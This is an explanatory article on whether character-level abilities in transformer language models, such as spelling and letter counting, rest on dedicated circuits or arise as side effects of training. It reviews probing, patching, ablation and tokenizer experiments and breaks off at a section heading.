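# Character-level reasoning in transformer language models: dedicated circuits or a side effect of training

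## Tokens, letters and what counts as a dedicated circuit

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, or piece, of a text. In nearly all current models, a token can be longer than a single letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and gives the model one number for each, so the model never receives the letters inside a token. Even so, language models can often spell a word, build an acronym or make sense of a misspelling. Researchers call these abilities character-level reasoning. The same models have been oddly bad at some related tasks, such as counting the letters in a word.

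Researchers have looked inside these networks for a dedicated circuit, meaning a small set of internal parts that handles letters and does little else. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found none. They describe the signal as "scattered and weakly coordinated" across many layers and conclude that character-level reasoning "emerges only as a side effect of training". This conclusion combines a claim about how the model works with a claim about how training produced the ability. The two claims need different evidence, and both "dedicated circuit" and "side effect" need precise definitions.

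### How a word becomes numbers

The tokenizer cl100k_base, which OpenAI released for GPT-4, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes the model the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Each number is a position in a fixed list of about 100,000 strings. The letters "a" and "w" can't be worked out from the number 675 alone, and 676 stands for an unrelated string. When a space comes before the word, as it does in the middle of a sentence, the word and its space are a single entry in the list, so the model receives only one number. No arithmetic connects that number to the other three.

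These chunks are subword tokens. The most common type of tokenizer, byte-pair encoding, builds its list of tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring strings that often occur together. The merge rules may themselves be a source of letter knowledge. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, describe each resulting token as a discrete symbol "with no internal structure".

The model first looks up each number in a table to get a token embedding, a vector of perhaps a thousand learned values. These values are usually random before training, so any information an embedding later contains about letters comes from training. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model must have learned that token 496 contains one r and token 15717 contains two, and then add them.

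### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for every token position, the residual stream, which starts out as the token embedding. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after a given layer as a sum:

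stream after layer L = embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to L + MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

The sum is the reason researchers can hope to take a model apart at all. Since every part only adds its output to the stream, one can ask what a single part contributed, or what happens without it. (The parts still depend on one another, because each reads what earlier ones wrote.)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. When the task is to count the r's in "strawberry", an MLP at "berry" could turn that token's embedding into something like "contains two r's", but only attention heads could combine that with the single r in "str" or carry the total to the answer position, the last token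 of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. There the output layer converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities.

The best-known example of such parts working together involves names rather than letters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a few "name mover" heads, active at the answer position, copy the remaining name. A set of parts that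 together carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

### Probes, the logit lens, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the number of r's in a word, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on words it has not seen in training, the vectors contain the information in some form. But because the probe is itself trained, it might work out part of the answer on its own. Itzhak and Levy therefore also ran their spelling probe on random vectors, from which it failed to spell a single token. A letter-count probe needs a further check because long words tend to contain more e's than short ones, so a classifier given only the word's length would do better than guessing. The probe has to beat the accuracy achievable from such simple facts about the word, which is called the word-only floor. Even a probe that does so shows only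 that the information is present, and the rest of the model may never use it.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output layer to a vector from the middle of the network to show which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Researchers use it to follow a prediction as it forms and sometimes disappears across layers. However, it detects only information that is already in the format of an output token. A middle layer could hold a letter count in some other format that a probe can read but the lens can't.

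Neither method changes anything in the model, so neither can show that a part causes the answer. Ablation can, because it switches a part off and measures what the model can no longer do. The difficulty is deciding what "off" means. Setting the output to zero can mislead, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences. This removes the information that varies between sentences, such as which name appears, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is a name. The choice of replacement can decide the result. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zeroing a set of neurons led to a completely different conclusion about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

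Other parts of a model can also compensate for an ablated component. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads, "backup" heads that normally do little took over part of the job. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of what was lost. Ablation would then show only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

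Activation patching is more targeted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but with one vector replaced by its saved counterpart from the clean run. If the clean answer comes back, that vector was sufficient, in this setting, to restore it. Putting a corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the clean vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

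To measure how far the answer comes back, researchers compute a restoration score:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a measure of how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's answer in that run. Datta and colleagues use the logit of the right count minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong ones. One of their prompt pairs asks for the number of a's in "apple" (clean, answer 1) and in "ada" (corrupted, answer 2). With invented logits, the calculation might go like this:

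| Run | Logit of "1" | Logit of "2" | Logit of "3" | Preference for "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("apple") | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Corrupted ("ada") | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Patched | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

Restoration is (0.5 + 1.0) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so this one vector recovers half of the difference. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further from the right answer.

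A patch can raise the restoration score without carrying any information about letters. If it merely scrambled the model so that all three counts got the same logit, the preference would be 0 and the restoration 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the individual logits as well. They also point out that patching finds only parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "apple" for "ada" can reveal parts that carry information about the word, but it will miss any part that registers only which letter the question asks about, because that letter is the same in both prompts.

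### Where an ability comes from and how a model carries it out

An ability can be a side effect of training and also have a dedicated circuit, though people often treat these as alternatives. "Side effect of training" describes how the ability arises. The training objective doesn't directly target it, but it develops because it helps predict text or accompanies something that does. "Dedicated circuit" describes which parts of the trained model implement the ability. Every circuit in a trained model arises from training, but as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, OpenAI didn't specifically train GPT-2 small to identify indirect objects, yet Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do it.

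All four combinations are possible:

| | Dedicated circuit | Work spread over many shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training asks for the ability directly** | A small transformer that trains only on modular arithmetic and develops a compact algorithm for it | A model that trains on letter-counting exercises and improves through slight changes almost everywhere |
| **Training never asks for it directly** | Completing "John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues describe it | Letter counting, as Datta and colleagues describe it |

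The case in the top right cell is hypothetical but plausible. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions regardless of how many parts of the model produce them. Researchers who want compact circuits have to add constraints, and Barez and colleagues review several attempts, such as training that forces most of a model's weights to zero.

The rows are harder to separate than the columns. Text from the internet includes spelling lists, crossword answers and acronyms with their expansions, and knowing about letters helps a model predict those passages. How well "never asks directly" describes training therefore depends on how much such text there is and how much of the ability it accounts for. Finding out requires removing some of the data, changing the training objective, or tracking the ability across successive saved versions of the model. Patching and ablation are applied to the finished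 model and can only help distinguish between the columns. The failure of Datta and colleagues to find specialised heads is evidence about how the ability is implemented, and it would be equally compatible with a model whose developers had trained it specifically to count.

### Four tests for a dedicated circuit

A circuit is dedicated if it is small, is necessary for the model to do the task, works consistently across inputs, and does little else.

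Whether a circuit counts as small depends on the unit used to measure it. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads but 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. There is no agreed cut-off for how small a dedicated circuit must be.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a circuit, but removing any large enough set of parts will damage a model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compare the loss from removing a circuit with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and make-up. Researchers usually also require the circuit to be sufficient, meaning that it can do the task when everything else is off.

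Li and Subramani argue that necessity and sufficiency leave too much open as criteria for a circuit, and they add consistency and specificity. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and the John-and-Mary task, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They did this first with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, then with individual neurons inside the MLPs. With whole components, 88.6% of the units in a typical example's circuit recurred in the circuits for at least half of the examples, compared with 3.9% when they used neurons.

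Component circuits were less specific to their tasks than neuron circuits. On average, removing a task's own component circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, while for neurons the difference was 29.4 points. The component circuits were consistent largely because different tasks shared the same circuit. In one of the models, all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

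This result complicates any claim to have found a spelling circuit. A handful of components may pass the tests of need and consistency because the model needs them for everything. This is easy to check by removing the supposed spelling components and testing the model on addition or the John and Mary task. A study that reports only the damage to spelling has not ruled it out.

Circuit searches can also give inconsistent results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the circuit for a single behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Li and Subramani ran two automatic search methods on the same tasks. The component circuits that the two methods found for one task overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than the circuits that a single method found for two different tasks (0.56). Finding one circuit also doesn't rule out others. *Everything, Everywhere,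 All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small networks that found several different circuits, each of which reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three demanding statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it removes the ability entirely, and whether it is free of unnecessary connections. The two circuits that programmers had written into a model by hand passed all three. None of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models passed all three, and the John-and-Mary circuit, the textbook example, failed every one, though it was still far better than a random selection of parts. Trained models seem to contain circuits that are dedicated to a degree, and a letter circuit should not have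 to meet a standard that the textbook example fails.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can miss a circuit that exists. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if a result requires two heads, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still wrong, so a sweep that restores one head at a time misses both. If either head is enough, breaking only one in a clean run has no effect because the other still produces the result. Zhang and Nanda searched for the John-and-Mary circuit by patching single heads and measuring logit differences, and they detected only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had needed a finer form of patching and a lot of inspection by hand to find the circuit.

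Those are failures of the search. The model may also be unable to do the task, in which case a failed search is very little evidence about how models do it. Patching traces the causes of a correct answer. A model that picks at random among "1", "2" and "3" will be right a third of the time, and a researcher can patch those cases, but the correct answers have no common cause. One word happens to push the model towards "2" because of its meaning, another because of its frequency, and averaging over a thousand such words will show weak effects in many places. That pattern would look just like an ability implemented diffusely, even though the model doesn't have the ability.

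Intermediate cases are also unclear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits for the same answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. Li and Subramani, who also tracked a small model through its training, found their measure of need hard to interpret while accuracy was near chance. Failing to find a circuit is therefore stronger evidence that none exists when the model is better at the task. The models whose results were described as "scattered and weakly coordinated" scored close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

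## How letter knowledge gets into token embeddings

The token embedding is the natural place to look for a model's knowledge of letters, because a token's spelling and embedding are both the same in every context. Training adjusts embeddings only to improve the model's predictions of text, so if an embedding contains information about a token's letters, that information must have come from learning to predict text.

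### Reading letters from an embedding

Itzhak and Levy built a spelling probe, a small language model that takes the embedding of one token and writes out the token letter by letter. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% from those of GPT2-Medium. Both models have about 350 million parameters.

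Part of this success came from similarities between tokens. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" may get "dogs" right just because the two embeddings are similar. For each test token, Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the probe's training data the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings, along with any that shared the test token's dictionary form. The scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%, which is still high given that a single wrong letter counts as a failure. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and has no further layers. On whole words and with the same filter, the probe correctly spelled only 1.6% of GloVe's vocabulary, compared with 9.9% of RoBERTa-Base's.

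Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used a simpler test. They trained 26 small neural networks, one for each letter, to tell from an embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the examples did, so guessing would score about 50. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they reported an average F1 score of 93.7. (F1 combines the share of a letter's tokens that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.)

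That average is too high. In the same paper, the scores for U, A, O and E lie between 83 and 86, and the letters it lists as scoring above 93 are rare ones such as Q and Z. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the earlier paper's reported averages match its own chart only for the letter Z. When they ran the test themselves and counted all the letters, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%.

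They also corrected for token length, which can let a probe beat chance without any knowledge of letters. Embeddings do hold hints about length, since short words tend to be frequent function words. Sato and Sasano therefore chose examples with and without each letter so that both groups had the same mix of lengths, which lowered every score:

| Model | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
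| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT-base-uncased | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT (Sato and Sasano's own) | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| BERT-Tiny (Sato and Sasano's own) | 63.3% | 60.8% |

Researchers disagree somewhat about the form in which embeddings hold this information. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes were MLPs, which can do some computation of their own. In a LessWrong post, two researchers who sign as MW and JB used linear probes on GPT-J instead. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define one direction in the space of embeddings, and the total measures how far a token lies along it. The linear probes scored nearly as well as the MLPs. However, MW and JB tested them on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those the probes had trained on, so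 memorisation may account for some of the result. The linear probes beat the MLPs on J, Q, X and Z, which MW and JB suspect is a sign of overfitting.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025) report in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings of four models of about 7 billion parameters, but they give no figures for this. Their non-linear probe recovered the first letter over 80% of the time in three of the four models, and later letters less often. By contrast, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *Character Information in Language Models* on words absent from the training data, and found that about 70% of the letter signal at a word's own tokens was already in the embedding. Because they tested 16 models, the linear result is unlikely to be only memorisation.

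### Early tests of where the letters come from

Kaushal and Mahowald also looked for the source of the information, and their results give little support to two possible sources. One is the many alphabetical lists in internet text, which put words with the same first letter next to each other. If these lists were the main source, the probes should do noticeably better on first letters than on later ones. But the GPT-J probes found second letters almost as often as first letters (94.5% versus 95.2%), and they still did better than chance on letters ten or more places into a token. The other possible source is text that spells a word out, as in "t h e". Common words are presumably spelled out most often, yet the probes did no better on frequent tokens, and perhaps slightly worse.

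Grammar explains a little more of this letter knowledge. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb also indicates that it probably contains a "y". Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to predict letters from grammatical labels alone, such as "plural noun" or "name of a person". The better version reached an average F1 of 61.2, against about 50 for a control, and its best letters included "s" and "y", which appear in common English endings. The same kind of probe scored far higher with GPT-J's full embeddings.

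Their other suggestion is that models learn about letters because a tokenizer can split one word in many ways. In GPT's tokenizer, "dictionary" with a space before it is a single token. Without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like this one, with all its forms and misspellings, has over 200 tokenizations in a sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but information about letters would give it a general solution that also works for splits absent from its training data.

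If this is right, more varied splitting should produce more letter knowledge. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this with simple word vectors instead of a transformer, randomly choosing alternative splits for a fraction of the words in the training text. The probe's F1 was 63.2 with no random splits, 66.0 with 5%, and 62.3 with 50%, where each token probably occurred too rarely in the small corpus. The gain at 5% was small but consistent across repeated runs, and it is weak evidence about large transformers.

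### Training on scrambled text

Sato and Sasano trained transformers from scratch and changed the text or the tokenizer to see which changes removed the models' knowledge of letters. Most of these experiments used nanoGPT, a 12-layer model that predicts the next token, trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text. With ordinary English and a byte-pair tokenizer, it scored 66.7%, as shown in the table above. It scored much higher on short tokens (80.4% for three letters or fewer) than on long ones (62.3% for seven or more). The first of five versions saved during training already scored 61.4%, so much of the knowledge appeared early.

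They scrambled the training text in two ways. Word substitution gives every entry in the vocabulary a random string and uses it consistently. "She dreams she is dreaming" becomes "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans", and "she" is "wij" wherever it occurs. The text keeps its grammar and meaning, but a word's spelling no longer has anything to do with either. Character perturbation draws a new random letter every time, so the same sentence might become "xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez". This leaves only spaces, capitals and word lengths. Sato and Sasano trained models on each kind of text, once with a byte-pair tokenizer and once with every whole word as a single token:

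| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Word substitution | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Sato and Sasano expected about 50% on text made of random letters, because it has no words, grammar or spelling rules from which a model could learn about letters. They got this result with whole-word tokens, but the model still reached 58.2% with byte-pair tokens, so the information about letters must come from the tokenizer.

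### How the order of merges reveals letters

A byte-pair tokenizer starts from single characters and applies its merge rules in a fixed order of priority. Sato and Sasano illustrate the effect of this order with the string "abcd" at the start of a word. In the table below, "_" stands for the space before the string, and the two columns differ only in whether the rule that joins "b" and "c" comes before or after the rule that joins "c" and "d".

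| Step | "b"+"c" has priority | "c"+"d" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Separate characters | _ · a · b · c · d | _ · a · b · c · d |
| Join "_" and "a" | _a · b · c · d | _a · b · c · d |
| Join the pair with priority | _a · bc · d | _a · b · cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | _a · bcd | _ab · cd |

In the middle column, the tokenizer has already merged "b" and "c" into "bc" when it reaches the rule for "c" and "d", so that rule doesn't apply. The same five characters become "_a" and "bcd" under one rule order and "_ab" and "cd" under the other.

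The model receives only the numbers of these tokens, but the merge order affects which numbers follow which. Suppose the merge "b"+"c" has high priority. When "b" comes right before "c" in a word, the two letters will then usually end up in the same token, so a token ending in "b" will rarely come directly before one beginning with "c". To predict well, the model has to give every token beginning with "c" a lower probability after any token ending in "b". One efficient way to do this is for the embeddings of all tokens ending in "b" to have something in common, which a probe can find. Sato and Sasano checked the underlying pattern in their tokenized text and found that letter pairs with low-priority merges did occur more often across token boundaries.

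An ordinary byte-pair tokenizer derives its rules from text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the text. Sato and Sasano therefore wrote their own tokenizer. Its vocabulary is every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space (36,556 entries). They shuffled the order of the merges within fixed stages. A model trained on random letters with this tokenizer scored 62.4%. They then replaced each token in the tokenized text with a random token of the same length, keeping the leading spaces in place. This destroys the pattern of which token follows which and changes little else, and the score dropped to 50.1%.

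The scores for individual positions fit the explanation. For tokens at the start of a word, the probe scored 49.8% on the first letter, 54.4% on the second and 90.6% on the third. This tokenizer always joins a word's first letter, whatever it is, to the preceding space before making any other merge, so that letter doesn't affect where the word splits. The third letter is at the edge of its token, and the split falls there only because the tokenizer made another merge instead of joining that letter to the next one.

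### Spelling patterns inside words

In real English, some letter sequences are also much more likely than others. Hardly any word begins with "ck", and "tch" tends to follow a short vowel. A piece of a word therefore gives clues about the letters in the next piece, whatever the merge rules are. To measure this effect alone, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT on ordinary English with a tokenizer that cuts every word into three-letter pieces instead of using merge rules, so that "enterprise" becomes "_ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on tokens from inside words and 50.1% on tokens that begin a word. They attribute the 30-point gap to spelling constraints, because the letters in an inner piece are limited by the piece before it, while a first piece has only a space before it.

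This explains the 80.3% well, but the 50.1% score for first pieces is puzzling. The constraints should work in both directions. For example, a vowel or a "y" nearly always follows "_str", whereas many consonants can follow "_sta", so having different embeddings for the two should help a model predict the next piece. First pieces should therefore show at least a trace of letter knowledge, and Sato and Sasano do not discuss why they show none. The high score for pieces inside words seems more solid than the exact size of the gap between the two scores.

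Sato and Sasano also compared these models with one that used a normal byte-pair tokenizer, testing only tokens of up to three letters. On tokens that begin a word, the probe scored 75.3% for the byte-pair model, 25 points higher than for the fixed cut, and they attribute the gap to merge rules. But some of the gap could arise because the two tokenizers produce different sets of tokens. A byte-pair tokenizer has entries only for strings that are common in its training text, while cutting words into threes produces rare ones too.

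### Meaning and word endings

Whole-word tokens have no merges and no boundaries inside words. Ordinary English still produced a score of 61.2%, 11.2 points above chance, and word substitution removed that entire margin. So some letter knowledge must also come from the relation between how English words are spelled and how people use them.

One such relation is between sound and meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all have to do with sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" with holding on. If the "sl" words have similar embeddings because of what they mean, a probe for the letter "l" can learn to recognise that cluster without learning anything more general about "l". Sato and Sasano prevented this by grouping words by the letter before the target letter and putting each group entirely in either the probe's training data or its test data. A probe trained on "sl" words might then be tested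 only on "pl" and "bl" words. The score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, or to 57.8% when they grouped words by the letter after the target instead.

To test the role of affixes, they changed the training text again. A model trained on text without inflections, such as the plural "-s" and the past-tense "-ed", scored 58.2%. When they also removed endings that turn one kind of word into another, such as "-ly" and "-tion", the score was 57.3%.

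Each of these drops is roughly a third of the 11.2 points, but they can't simply be added together because the tests overlap. When the target letter is "y", for example, grouping words by the preceding letter puts all the "-ly" adverbs into one group, so the test for links between sound and meaning also removes an affix. The paper describes the affix test inconsistently. One passage implies that the retrained models used whole-word tokens, and another says that they used a byte-pair tokenizer. If the second is correct, the right baseline would be 66.7%, and the drops would be 8.5 and 9.4 points instead of 3.0 and 3.9.

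### From small models to large ones

In the experiments with random letters, the training text contained no dictionaries, spelling lists or crosswords, and the model was trained only to predict the next token. Letter knowledge can therefore arise without any training on spelling, which makes it a side effect of training in the sense defined earlier. Models also seem to learn as much of it as they need for prediction, since Itzhak and Levy found that adding spelling information to the embeddings beforehand made no lasting difference to training.

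It is much less clear how much of large models' letter knowledge this explains. GPT-J scores 17 points higher than nanoGPT on the matched test, and Sato and Sasano did not investigate why. A larger model might extract more from the same cues. It might also learn from text that spells words out, which Sato and Sasano say they did not fully exclude. Such text could even partly explain the drop under word substitution, because the substitution garbles lines like "dog: d o g" too. Kaushal and Mahowald found that frequent tokens are no easier to probe, which is mild evidence against spelled-out text as the main source. The evidence is only mild because common words may not be the ones people spell out most, since dictionaries and spelling lists also cover many difficult words.

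Sato and Sasano also trained all their models on English from a single web corpus. Kaushal and Mahowald found letter information for the Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari scripts in a multilingual model, with F1 scores between 76 and 81, but did not test how it arose. Merge rules should have some effect in any language with a byte-pair tokenizer, but the contribution of spelling patterns and affixes presumably varies a good deal between languages.

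### Whether the model uses the letters in an embedding

MW and JB also tested whether GPT-J itself can use the letter information that their probes found. They asked it whether a token contains a given letter, and it had to answer yes or no with its next token. GPT-J did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes to everything, although the probes could read the correct answer from the embedding. It was much better at first letters. When prompted to complete a sentence stating a string's first letter, GPT-J gave the right letter for 96.7% of tokens. Using only the embedding and choosing the closest of 26 first-letter directions gave the right letter for 98.7%.

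Such similar scores might be a coincidence, so MW and JB edited the embeddings to see whether the model's answers would change:

edited embedding = embedding − k × (the part of the embedding along its first letter's direction)

With k = 1, the edit removes that part completely, and GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5% of tokens. With k = 2, the edit reverses that part. GPT-J was wrong for 25.2% of tokens, and in 91% of those cases it named another letter from the same token, most often the second. General damage to the embedding would probably not produce such a consistent pattern of errors. MW and JB also tried adding the direction of a different letter to 100 tokens, using three random letters for each. GPT-J gave the new letter as the first letter in about 94% of the 300 trials, and in 98% after they corrected for differences in the directions' lengths.

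The edits often left a word's meaning intact. After the edit with k = 2, GPT-J no longer gave "h" as the first letter of "hatred", but it still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. So first-letter information in GPT-J is to some extent separate from meaning, and the model uses it when asked for a word's first letter.

GPT-J can't be using only these directions. The method that picks the closest direction began to fail at an average k of about 1.1, but GPT-J typically kept giving the right letter until k was about four times as large. For a few tokens, such as "contact", it still gave the right letter at k = 29. Results for very large edits are hard to interpret because the edits push an embedding far outside the range of normal tokens, and GPT-J's definitions eventually turn into nonsense. MW and JB did not trace which attention heads or MLPs read the first-letter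 directions, so their edits show that GPT-J uses the information but don't identify a circuit that does so.

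## Spelling a word out and answering questions about its letters

The edits by MW and JB concerned a token's first letter. To spell the whole token, a model needs every letter in the right order. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reported that sufficiently large models spell almost perfectly without direct access to letters, and called this the "spelling miracle" because a token's spelling is hard to infer from the contexts in which it occurs. Embeddings alone may not hold enough information to spell whole tokens. LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, spelled 94% of its tokens correctly in a test by Hiraoka and Inui, whereas Itzhak and Levy recovered the spellings of at most a third of a vocabulary from the embeddings of much smaller models. The later layers might add information about letters or just make better use of what the embedding already holds.

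### Spelling a token letter by letter

Hiraoka and Inui tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B, after finding in preliminary trials that models of about 3 billion parameters spelled too poorly to study. They used only strings with at least five lowercase letters that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, because if a word like "tokens" were split into "token" and "s", the model could get the last letter from a token containing only that letter. Each prompt gave three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token and a colon. The model then had to spell out the new token.

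LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9%. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of tokens. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. They did worse on later letters but were still above 70% on the fifth.

Probes on the embeddings did worse than the models, and the difference grew with each successive letter. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that a model can take the first letter from the embedding but gets the later ones mainly from higher layers.

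However, the model has some advantage over the embedding probe in this comparison. When a model predicts the sixth letter of the token "libert", it can already see "l i b e r", and only a few letters are likely to come next in English. A probe that predicts a late letter from the embedding doesn't see the earlier letters. Hiraoka and Inui report no baseline for how well the earlier letters alone predict the next one, so some of the growing difference may come from ordinary spelling patterns. Their finding that long tokens were hardly more difficult to spell than short ones would fit this explanation, since the later letters of a long word are often easy to guess.

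### The layer at which the next letter appears

Hiraoka and Inui trained the same kind of probe on the residual stream after each layer to see where in the network the letters become available. The probe takes the vector at the answer position, which is the position just before the letter in question. For the third letter of "token", the model receives "token : t o", and the probe is trained to recover "k" from the vector at "o".

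The probes had some success in the early layers, then usually did worse until their accuracy rose sharply. Hiraoka and Inui call the layer where this rise happens the "breakthrough" layer. They locate it by the average improvement from one layer to the next, excluding the first letter. In LLaMA3-8B it is about 45% of the way through the network, and in Gemma-7B it comes later. The improvement is smaller in Amber-6.7B. When the researchers separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces, the jump came at about the same layer and was easier to see. Accuracy kept rising after the jump, especially in the last two layers, and ended close to the accuracy of the model's own spelling.

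That final agreement is expected because the last vector at this position determines which token the model predicts, so a probe there reads the model's answer. The breakthrough layer therefore shows when the answer starts to form at the position where the model must give it. The same letter might have been readable much earlier at the word's own position, which Hiraoka and Inui did not probe after the embedding. Their results are compatible with the upper layers either working out the spelling or retrieving one already encoded at the word's position.

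Their analysis of attention gives some support to the second possibility. For 1,000 tokens that each model spelled correctly, they measured how much attention went to the target token in each layer. In three of the four models, the token received the most attention in the breakthrough layer. Each model has around 30 layers, so three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Amber-6.7B was the exception. Hiraoka and Inui think this is because its embeddings hold so little information about letters that the model has to draw on more of the context.

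The attention weights are averages over all the heads in a layer, so one strong head could give the same result as many weak ones. The average also includes attention from positions that are not predicting a letter, such as the colon and the target token. A large weight shows that a head copies something from the token, but the copied information could be the token's meaning or identity instead of its letters.

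### Neurons that affect spelling

Hiraoka and Inui also looked for individual neurons, meaning single values inside an MLP, that help produce each letter. They borrowed the method from work on "knowledge neurons". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces that term to a claim that MLPs store facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The method gives each neuron a score:

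attribution = (neuron's value ÷ 20) × (sum of 20 slopes)

Each slope is the rate at which the probability of the correct letter changes with the neuron's value. The slope is measured at twenty evenly spaced points, from one twentieth of the neuron's actual value up to the full value. If the neuron's value is 2 and the average slope is 0.03, the score is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so the neuron adds about six percentage points to the probability of the correct letter. The score in effect estimates what would happen if the neuron were set to zero, so it has the same weakness as ablation with zeros.

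For each letter position, Hiraoka and Inui selected the neurons that scored in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. The neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle layers, at roughly the depth of the breakthrough, while those for later letters were mostly near the end of the network. More neurons met the threshold for the first letter than for later ones. Hiraoka and Inui take this to mean that models start spelling with a general mechanism and then rely on neurons that are more specific to the token.

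The 75% rule makes "knowledge" a misleading name for what these neurons do. A neuron that stored the spelling of one token or a few related ones would matter for only a handful of the 1,000 tokens, so it would fail the test. The neurons that pass matter for hundreds of unrelated tokens, so they probably do something more general, such as making the next output a single letter. This method would therefore mostly miss any spellings that models store in their MLPs.

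The researchers then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each position in LLaMA3-8B, a tiny fraction of the model's several hundred thousand MLP neurons. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and more substantially from the third letter on. This tests directly whether the neurons affect spelling, but the researchers did not compare the damage with that from switching off 100 random neurons in the same layers, or check whether the model could still do other tasks. The effect on early letters may be weaker because those neurons matter less, or because others take over when they are off, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

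### One word with and without a question

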